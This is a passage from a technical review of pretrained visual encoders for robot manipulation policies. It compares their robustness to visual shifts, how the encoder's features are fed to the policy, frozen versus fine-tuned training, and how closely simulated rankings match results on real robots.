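Hiding everything except the 3D points of selected objects and the arm hurt performance. In a task where the robot had to put a can in place and sometimes go around an obstacle, the method that did this succeeded only 3% of the time with clutter and an obstacle present, compared with 52% for plain DINOv2 and 80% for RoboMP-DINOv2.

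Qi and Yang present these results as a test of complete systems and don't claim to have measured the effect of any single component. One of their smaller experiments, which combined new colours with clutter, suggests that much of the improvement came from how they randomised colours. In a task that required pulling a tool, plain DINOv2 never succeeded after training with random colours over the whole image. Recolouring only the selected objects raised its success rate to 34%, and RoboMP-DINOv2 reached 38%. Marking the objects made more difference when the robot had to place a cube. Plain DINOv2 succeeded 2% of the time with whole-image recolouring and 8% with object recolouring, while RoboMP-DINOv2 reached 24%.

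They also measured how far an encoder's features move when clutter is added and nothing else changes. The features of RoboMP-DINOv2 moved less than those of plain DINOv2 in four of five tasks. The exception was stacking cubes with two arms, where they moved slightly more, yet RoboMP-DINOv2 succeeded in 81% of cluttered trials and plain DINOv2 in 41%. The effect of a feature change on the action depends on how the policy uses that feature, not only on the size of the change, so measuring feature stability is not a safe substitute for testing the policy.

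### The shifts that remain hard

Clutter is a different problem from a change of lighting, because a darker room alters every patch in a similar way, while a new object adds patches that look as real as the target. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) shows the difference on a real two-armed robot. Training with parts of the camera views hidden raised average success in changed scenes from 15.3% to 68.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from two new backgrounds and low light, where average success without this training works out at about 4%. With distractors, success rose from 49.3% to 56.0%. Distractors were the mildest of the four shifts without this training and the hardest with it, so the difficulty of a shift depends partly on how the model was trained.

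Changes of background can also remain a problem. In *Mask World Model* (2026), a robot model designed to focus on the meaningful parts of a scene succeeded in 42.1% of real trials across changes of background, lighting and colour, compared with 19.2% and 12.5% for two rival systems. It succeeded in 56.3% of trials when the lighting changed and 42.5% when the colour changed, which implies about 27.5% when the background changed.

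Changes of scene are harder to handle in combination. When Qi and Yang tested new colours together with clutter, even the best method failed in most trials. Real scenes often combine several changes, and *All-For-One* (2026) tested its policy with altered desk mats, lighting, clutter and object placement. The policy, which had learned from depth and segmentation cues during training, succeeded in 64.5% of trials in familiar conditions and about 53% in the altered ones.

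Changes of camera angle have been studied less in this work. Burns and colleagues trained separate policies for two camera angles but didn't move the camera between training and testing, and Chapin and colleagues tested only distractors, textures and lighting. LIBERO-Plus is a broader test, with seven kinds of change that include viewpoint, according to *V-JEPA Policy* (2026).

The ranking can also depend on how researchers report robustness. A policy that falls from 80% to 50% success keeps 63% of its original success, while one that falls from 20% to 18% keeps 90% but still fails 82% of the time. The Qwen encoder in the tests by Sharma and colleagues is a milder example. The success rate in the changed scene is usually more useful than the share retained, provided the original rate is reported with it.

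### Robustness and new tasks

A robust encoder need not be a good starting point for new tasks. Policies built on R3M were among the best at unfamiliar tasks in the scenes they were trained in, but they performed poorly when those scenes changed. Similarly, in the Atari comparison by Kim and colleagues, encoders trained with rewards did best when familiar games changed in details such as colour, while a video-based encoder did best after behaviour cloning in games with new mechanics.

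There is also a reason in principle. Robustness to a change in $c$, such as an object's colour, is easiest to guarantee if the encoder discards $c$ altogether:

$$f(s, c) = f(s, c') \text{ for all } c, c'$$

But a later task may depend on $c$. Suppose a robot has to put red blocks on the left and green blocks on the right, both colours are equally common, and the blocks differ only in colour. If the encoder gives identical features for both colours, no policy can sort more than half of the blocks correctly on average.

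Qi and Yang's kitchen task shows something close to this. A green light on the stove means the robot should take the pot off, and a red light means it should put butter in. Plain DINOv2, trained with random colours over the whole image, succeeded only 25% of the time with the green light and 19% with the red. RoboMP-DINOv2, trained with random colours only on the selected objects, succeeded 88% and 71% of the time. Its encoder could ignore the colour of the pot and still use the colour of the light, but only because someone had specified in advance which colours were irrelevant, which isn't possible when the tasks are unknown.

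Robustness and transfer are compatible if the encoder keeps the details of a scene and the policy learns which ones to use. State prediction favours encoders that keep details, including lighting and material, but it does not show whether a policy trained in one room can learn to ignore the irrelevant ones.

### Changing one property of an encoder

The direct way to test which property of an encoder makes a policy robust is to change one property and measure the effect, because correlations across ready-made encoders can't settle the question.

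Dong and colleagues came close to this for state prediction. They fine-tuned five encoders in MetaWorld on two losses together:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda L_{\text{state}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second loss. Adding state prediction raised the success rate of every encoder, by between 2.8 points for DINOv2 and 7.2 for MoCo v3. The gains were smaller, from 1.7 to 4.8 points, when the encoders learned state prediction first and the task afterwards. This is better evidence than a correlation that learning the state helps control. But the extra loss also gave the encoders exact labels that ordinary fine-tuning did not, and the researchers didn't test the resulting policies under new lighting, textures or clutter.

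A fuller experiment would further train four copies of one encoder on the same images for the same number of steps. One copy would keep only its original objective. The others would add a loss that improves object segmentation, a loss that improves state prediction, or both. The researchers would then have to check that each loss changed the intended property and left the other roughly unchanged. This may be the hardest part, since an encoder that separates objects better will often locate them better too.

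They would freeze the four encoders, train identical policies on them, and test every policy in the original scene and under each kind of shift separately. Writing $y$ for the success rate with the unaltered encoder and $y'$ for the rate with an altered one, the extra protection against a shift is

$$D = (y'_{\text{shift}} - y_{\text{shift}}) - (y'_{\text{original}} - y_{\text{original}})$$

Subtracting the change in the original scene separates robustness from a general improvement in the policy. When Chapin and colleagues increased the number of slots from 10 to 20, $D$ was $(60 - 46) - (61 - 76) = 29$ points. About half of that comes from worse performance in the original scene, so $D$ has to be reported with both success rates.

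The experiment should also make a property worse on purpose. If good segmentation protects a policy from clutter, then training the encoder to blur the boundaries between objects should make the policy perform worse in clutter, even if the encoder still captures the robot's joints and the lighting just as well. If the policy performs as well in clutter as before, the segmentation score is only a marker of something else, such as training on recoloured photographs, which DINO and MoCo v3 both used.

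## How much depends on the way the policy reads and adapts the encoder

An encoder's score depends partly on the policy that uses it. The policy may learn from demonstrations or from rewards, it may receive one vector per image or hundreds of patch tokens, and its training may update the encoder or leave it frozen. If these choices change which encoder scores highest, a ranking made with one kind of policy is a poor guide to the ranking with another.

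### Cloning, rewards and visual rewards

Hu and colleagues tested this with 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated tasks from MetaWorld, Franka Kitchen and Robosuite, another collection of robot-arm tasks. Nine were ResNets, including R3M, VIP and MoCo v2, and five were vision transformers (MoCo v3, DINO, MAE, iBOT and CLIP). The researchers used each encoder for behaviour cloning, for reinforcement learning with the simulator's rewards, and for learning with a visual reward, which the encoder supplies by comparing the robot's camera images with an expert's demonstration.

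R3M was the best encoder for behaviour cloning over all 21 tasks. With the visual reward, R3M came second to last, at an interquartile mean success rate of 25%, and MAE's success rate was close to zero in all three simulators. Encoders trained to match altered views of a whole photograph, such as MoCo v2 and DINO, did well.

The visual reward uses the features exactly as they are. It relies on the cosine distance between two feature vectors,

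$$c(z, z') = 1 - \frac{z \cdot z'}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert z' \rVert}$$

which depends only on their directions. Suppose an encoder gave every picture of a microwave the features $(10, x)$, where $x$ rises from 0 to 1 as the door opens. A policy could learn to use $x$ and ignore the 10. But the distance between the closed door and the open one is only 0.005, so small irrelevant differences in other features could easily outweigh it. Hu and colleagues suspect that MAE has this problem, with features that all point in roughly the same direction. When they compared two demonstrations of opening a door, MAE's features for a frame in one were about equally similar to those of nearly every frame in the other.

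Different measurements predicted success with the two methods. With the visual reward, success correlated at 0.91 with how accurately an encoder could classify ImageNet photographs by finding the most similar labelled ones. With behaviour cloning in Franka Kitchen, success correlated at −0.78 with a linear layer's error in recovering joint angles and object positions from the features. An encoder can therefore contain the information a cloning policy needs without giving similar features to similar situations.

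Reinforcement learning seemed to produce a third ranking. CLIP did extremely well in MetaWorld but worst in Robosuite. PixPro, a ResNet trained to match small regions of a photograph, came second to last in MetaWorld but was among the best in Robosuite. But when Hu and colleagues repeated the MetaWorld runs with six new random seeds, most scores changed a lot, R3M's by about 25 points. In a separate test, comparing two encoders reliably took at least 40 runs of each. Many reinforcement-learning comparisons in this field use three to six. The reversal between CLIP and PixPro could be largely chance, so the firmest evidence that rankings depend on the method is the contrast between behaviour cloning and the visual reward.

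### Twenty encoders with one policy

In November 2026 Liang and colleagues instead kept the policy fixed and compared 20 encoders. Their benchmark, HIVE-Bench, has 24 two-handed tasks in simulation. Twelve come from RoboCasa, where a humanoid robot with a camera on its head does kitchen tasks such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. The other 12 come from RoboTwin, where two arms with grippers do tasks such as opening a laptop. RoboTwin adds a camera on each wrist and randomly varies the clutter, lighting and textures.

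The shared policy has about 140 million weights. It generates the next 16 motor commands by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps, as DreamZero does. Attention layers give it access to every patch token from every camera. For the main comparison, the researchers froze the encoders and trained one policy per suite on all 12 tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations per task in RoboCasa and 500 in RoboTwin. They tested each policy 150 times on every task. The table gives success rates in per cent for 11 of the encoders, with their ranks among all 20 in brackets.

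| Encoder | Pre-training | RoboCasa | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 3D geometry from several views | 35.4 (1) | 50.0 (4) |
| C-RADIOv4 | Imitating several vision models | 34.8 (2) | 45.2 (7) |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation with masking | 32.3 (3) | 49.4 (5) |
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation with masking | 31.2 (4) | 30.4 (13) |
| SigLIP2 | Image-text matching, with other losses | 29.1 (6) | 44.2 (8) |
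| VC-1 | Masked autoencoding, mixed video and photographs | 28.4 (7) | 25.1 (16) |
| MAE | Masked autoencoding, ImageNet | 25.3 (8) | 26.7 (15) |
| Qwen3-VL | Language modelling with images | 19.6 (14) | 51.4 (3) |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Predicting video features | 18.7 (15) | 39.6 (10) |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet labels | 13.7 (18.5) | 18.6 (19) |
| CLIP | Image-text matching | 11.4 (20) | 21.3 (18) |

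The RoboCasa and RoboTwin rankings had a correlation of only 0.43. Qwen3-VL came 14th in RoboCasa and third in RoboTwin, where the top three were all vision-language models. The suites differ in robot, cameras, tasks, commands and number of demonstrations, so the results can't show which of these differences changed the rankings.

The type of pre-training did not predict performance well either. CLIP and SigLIP2 both learned to match images with text, but SigLIP2 scored 18 points higher in one suite and 23 points higher in the other. MAE and VC-1 have the same objective and size but learned from different images, and they scored within about three points of each other in both suites.

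Differences of a point or two mean little, because Liang and colleagues trained most policies only once. They retrained four encoders' RoboCasa policies with two more seeds, and the order of the four stayed the same. DINOv2's three scores averaged 29.9% and ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%, which is the score in the table. Its one-point lead over DINOv3 in RoboCasa could easily be chance, but its 19-point lead in RoboTwin probably isn't.

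### One vector or hundreds of patch tokens

Older studies often gave the policy a single vector for each image. One way to make it is to average the $N$ patch tokens $z_i$:

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

The average of the patch tokens stays the same if two tokens swap places. Each token usually contains some information about its own position, so the average retains some information about layout, but it dilutes small details. If a mug's handle covers two of DINOv2's 256 patches, those patches contribute less than 1% of the average.

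When Liang and colleagues averaged each encoder's tokens and retrained the policy in RoboCasa, the success rate fell from 32.3% to 9.9% with DINOv2 and from 31.2% to 6.4% with DINOv3. Other changes to the policy's input had much smaller effects. Adding the robot's joint positions raised success by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and doubling the number of DINOv3 tokens raised it by 1.2 points in RoboCasa and 4.2 in RoboTwin.

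*Patch Policy* (2026) shows that the benefit of patch tokens depends on the task. It pairs a frozen WebSSL encoder, pre-trained on web images, with two behaviour-cloning policies. VQ-BeT selects a movement from a learned set and adjusts it, while Diffusion Policy produces actions by removing noise. The table gives the share of the target covered in Push-T, the success rate in LIBERO Goal, and the average number of objects the robot placed correctly in BlockPush and Cube.

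| Policy | Features | Push-T | LIBERO Goal | BlockPush | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT | Summary vector | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| VQ-BeT | Average of patches | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| VQ-BeT | All patches | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Diffusion Policy | Summary vector | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Diffusion Policy | Average of patches | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.34 | 0.21 |
| Diffusion Policy | All patches | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.65 | 1.73 |

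Using all the patches instead of a single summary vector increased the score about sevenfold or more in Cube, but made no difference in LIBERO Goal because the single vector already gave near-perfect results. On a real arm, with a small DINOv2 encoder, VQ-BeT completed 49 of 60 trials with patch tokens and 39 with the summary vector. The tasks were plugging in a cable, putting three pens in a holder and hanging up a tool.

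The researchers also compared five encoders using patch tokens, and on any given task the encoders ranked in much the same order with both policies. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues, because both policies learned by copying demonstrations. It suggests that the ranking depends less on which of two good cloning policies is used than on whether the policy learns by cloning or from a visual reward.

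A policy that reads patch tokens has far more to process and store than one that receives a single vector. DINOv2 produces 256 tokens of 768 numbers for each image, or 196,608 numbers, which is more than the 150,528 in the image itself.

### What becomes of the older rankings

The policies in Hu et al. and R3M received one vector per image, so the two papers' rankings show which encoders summarise an image well for a small policy. These rankings may not apply to newer policies that receive every patch, especially for MAE, whose training never uses its summary vector.

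It is unclear how much the order of the encoders would change. Liang and colleagues averaged the tokens of only two encoders, DINOv2 and DINOv3, and DINOv2 stayed ahead. Their 20 encoders did not include R3M, which was the best for behaviour cloning in Hu and colleagues' study. No study described here has ranked a large set of encoders with both single vectors and patch tokens while keeping everything else the same.

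Choosing a different layer can also change an encoder's rank. Liang and colleagues normally took Qwen3-VL's features from its final layer. Using layer 16 instead raised its RoboCasa success rate from 19.6% to 30.2%, which would move it from 14th place to fifth if the other encoders kept their original features. In RoboTwin, the same change made less than a point of difference. Parisi and colleagues had similarly found that ResNets' earlier stages worked better for tasks that require fine control.

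### Adapting the encoder to the task

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned five of their encoders along with the policy. For RoboCasa they trained a separate policy for each task, so the scores with frozen encoders below are higher than in the previous comparison. Success rates are percentages.

| Encoder | RoboCasa, frozen | RoboCasa, fine-tuned | RoboTwin, frozen | RoboTwin, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
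| VGGT-Ω | 43.2 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 76.1 |
| DINOv2 | 37.3 | 39.7 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| DINOv3 | 32.5 | 41.9 | 30.4 | 48.6 |
| VC-1 | 32.6 | 38.8 | 25.1 | 44.0 |
| SigLIP2 | 29.8 | 30.9 | 44.2 | 48.7 |

Fine-tuning the encoder raised scores in all ten cases, by 1 to 26 points. In RoboTwin, the five encoders kept the same ranking, but the gaps between them changed a great deal. DINOv2's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 19 points to three, while VGGT-Ω's lead over DINOv2 grew from less than one point to 24. In RoboCasa, DINOv3 overtook DINOv2. A frozen comparison can therefore underrate an encoder whose features only need some adjustment.

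Fine-tuning never hurt these policies, probably because they had 500 or 1,000 demonstrations per task. Majumdar and colleagues had found that it ruined policies trained on a few dozen demonstrations. The results don't show whether the fine-tuned encoders would cope with unfamiliar kinds of visual shift. Jones and colleagues got better results on such shifts by fine-tuning only part of the encoder.

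In *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained encoders from scratch together with their policies, then froze each encoder and trained a new policy on it for a second task with similar scenes. In one case, a real arm learned to reach for a soft ball and then had to learn to put the ball in a bucket. With the encoder from the reaching task, it failed all 20 attempts. With an encoder trained on the bucket task, it succeeded 70% of the time using plain behaviour cloning and every time using Diffusion Policy. The first encoder had apparently learned to select the visual information needed for reaching, which is normally considered the policy's role.

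Wang and colleagues also tested four frozen encoders and one trained from scratch, each with four kinds of policy. The encoder trained from scratch averaged 86% over four simulated tasks. The best frozen encoder, a ResNet trained on ImageNet labels, averaged 64%, ahead of R3M at 57%, MVP at 53% and VIP at 15%. The choice of policy also made a large difference. The average over all five encoders was 34% with plain behaviour cloning and 67% with Diffusion Policy.

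The comparison between frozen and trained encoders isn't entirely fair. Most of the tasks had 200 demonstrations, more than the 5 to 100 typical of studies favouring frozen encoders. The network trained from scratch also had an output layer that records where features occur in the image, instead of the usual averaging. Part of its advantage may therefore come from keeping spatial information, as with patch tokens.

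Altering the training images can also decide whether fine-tuning pays off, as Hansen and colleagues had found in simulation. Silwal and colleagues tested this on real robots with two sizes of VC-1, using random shifts and changes of colour. The table gives average scores in per cent over four tasks. (The published averages are lower because they divide the sum of the four scores by five.)

| Encoder | Frozen | Frozen, altered images | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, altered images |
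|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-1, 86 million weights | 71 | 57 | 47 | 73 |
| VC-1, 307 million weights | 56 | 50 | 56 | 59 |

The smaller encoder scored 15 points higher than the larger one when both were frozen, but about 10 points lower when both were fine-tuned on unaltered images. Most of this reversal came from one task, picking up a bottle, where fine-tuning lowered the smaller encoder's success rate from 83% to 63% and raised the larger one's from 43% to 90%. Each rate is based on 30 trials.

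### More demonstrations or a larger encoder

Liang and colleagues found that adding demonstrations helped more reliably than using larger encoders. In RoboCasa, going from 50 to 1,000 demonstrations per task raised success by 24 to 28 points for all four encoders tested. In RoboTwin, more demonstrations also helped every encoder, but the gains differed enough to reverse the order of two of them. DINOv3 scored 14.3% and SigLIP2 9.3% with 50 demonstrations per task, but SigLIP2 led by 44.2% to 30.4% with 500.

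The effect of size depended on the encoder. In RoboCasa, DINOv2 scored 27.4% with 21 million weights, 32.3% with 86 million and 28.4% with 1.1 billion. The apparent decline from the middle version to the largest is mostly within the range of chance, since the middle version averaged 29.9% over three training runs. V-JEPA 2.1 improved much more, from 18.7% with 80 million weights to 36.2% with a billion, and in RoboTwin it rose from 39.6% to 55.9%. Its largest version outscored all 20 encoders in the main comparison in both suites. The main comparison used a smaller version with mediocre scores, so it understated how well video prediction can perform.

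### Choosing an encoder in advance

Training and testing a policy for every encoder is slow, so Liang and colleagues looked for a faster way to predict success. One of their best measures used inverse dynamics. They trained a small network on frozen features to predict the robot's commanded movement from two frames 16 steps apart. Across 17 encoders, leaving out the vision-language models, the network's error correlated with success at −0.75 in RoboTwin and −0.47 in RoboCasa. The RoboTwin correlation is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for the 25 measures they tried, but the RoboCasa one could be.

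The measure probably doesn't capture how well an encoder represents motion, because a version that used only one frame ranked the encoders in nearly the same order, with correlations of −0.65 and −0.50. The prediction target depends partly on the robot's current pose, so an encoder can do well by representing that pose accurately. The result also comes from encoders that were already trained, so it doesn't show that pre-training with inverse dynamics would produce a better one.

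The researchers also tested whether the measure could be used to shortlist encoders, by picking the five with the lowest error from a pool that now included the vision-language models. In RoboTwin, the best encoder on the shortlist had a success rate of 53.2%, close to the overall best of 53.7%. The best of five encoders chosen at random would average 50.5%. In RoboCasa, the shortlist's best encoder reached 31.2%, slightly below the 32.2% expected from random choice. The measure also failed to predict which encoders would do best after fine-tuning.

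Encoders that scored better on standard vision tests did not reliably give better control. Across nine encoders, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.07 with success in RoboCasa and 0.38 in RoboTwin, while error in estimating distances in driving scenes had zero correlation with success in both. Smooth features, which vary gradually across the image, correlated with success at 0.68 in RoboCasa but only 0.34 in RoboTwin. Burns and colleagues' segmentation score and Dong and colleagues' state-prediction score would need the same kind of check with other robots and policies.

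### Simulated rankings on real robots

Silwal and colleagues' correlation of about 0.9 between results in matched simulations and on real robots is less conclusive than it looks. Each data point is one encoder on one task, so the figure partly reflects some tasks being easier than others in both settings. Within each task, the correlation across the five encoders is 0.71 for pushing a cube, 0.79 for reaching a position, 0.79 for picking up a bottle and 0.66 for opening a drawer. These correlations are encouraging, but five encoders is a very small sample. Task difficulty also affects the negative correlation for CortexBench, because opening a drawer was much easier in MetaWorld than on the real arm with every encoder.

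In all four tasks, the encoder that did best on the real robot had also scored best, or tied for best, in the matched simulation. The simulated ranking of the other encoders was less reliable. At opening a drawer, MVP beat R3M in simulation, 50% to 37%, but R3M beat MVP on the real arm, 37% to 27%. In navigation, MVP and the two sizes of VC-1 all scored 60% or 61% in simulation, but they completed five, six and nine of ten real trips. With so few trips, that difference could be chance.

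Liang and colleagues tested three of their encoders on a real two-armed robot, with 50 demonstrations and 100 trials for each of three tasks. DINOv2 succeeded 49.7% of the time, DINOv3 41.0% and CLIP 17.0%, the same order as in both simulated suites. DINOv2 led in every task (placing a cube in a drawer, putting two cubes on a plate, and gripping a thin rod). CLIP clearly did worst, and DINOv2's lead over DINOv3 is about twice its standard error. But three encoders would match the simulated order by chance one time in six, and the researchers did not run the robot test on the vision-language models, whose ranks had differed most between the suites.

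### Separating the encoder from the policy

To settle how far encoder rankings depend on the policy, researchers would have to combine the same encoders with several kinds of policy. The score of encoder $e$ with policy $p$ can then be split into parts:

$$y_{ep} = \mu + \alpha_e + \beta_p + \gamma_{ep} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_e$ is how much better the encoder does than others across all policies, and $\beta_p$ is the same for the policy across all encoders. The term $\gamma_{ep}$ measures how well the encoder and policy suit each other, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation between training runs. If the $\gamma$ values are small compared with the $\alpha$ values, one ranking of encoders can serve for every policy.

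The RoboTwin fine-tuning results give a rough idea of how large $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are. If frozen and fine-tuned use are treated as two policies, the five $\alpha$ values have a standard deviation of about 10 points and the $\gamma$ values about 5. An encoder that did well frozen therefore usually did well fine-tuned too, but how researchers used the encoder still mattered about half as much as which encoder they chose. Because each policy had only one training run, some of the estimated $\gamma$ is really $\varepsilon$.

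A proper test could use eight encoders, including R3M and VC-1 to allow comparison with the older studies. R3M is a ResNet, but its final feature grid could serve as patch tokens. Each encoder would be tested both frozen and fine-tuned, with the policy receiving the average of its tokens, a learned summary of them or the full set. The tests should include new lighting and clutter as well as the original scenes, because the best way to use an encoder may be different in unfamiliar scenes.

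This comparison is feasible with behaviour cloning. Liang and colleagues needed about 16 hours on four graphics processors for a frozen run in RoboCasa with an 86-million-weight encoder, so three seeds of all 24 frozen combinations would take about seven weeks on the same machine. Fine-tuning would take longer. Reinforcement learning would need much more compute, because at 40 runs per combination, the 24 frozen combinations alone would require 960 runs. With far fewer runs, a change in the ranking could be noise.
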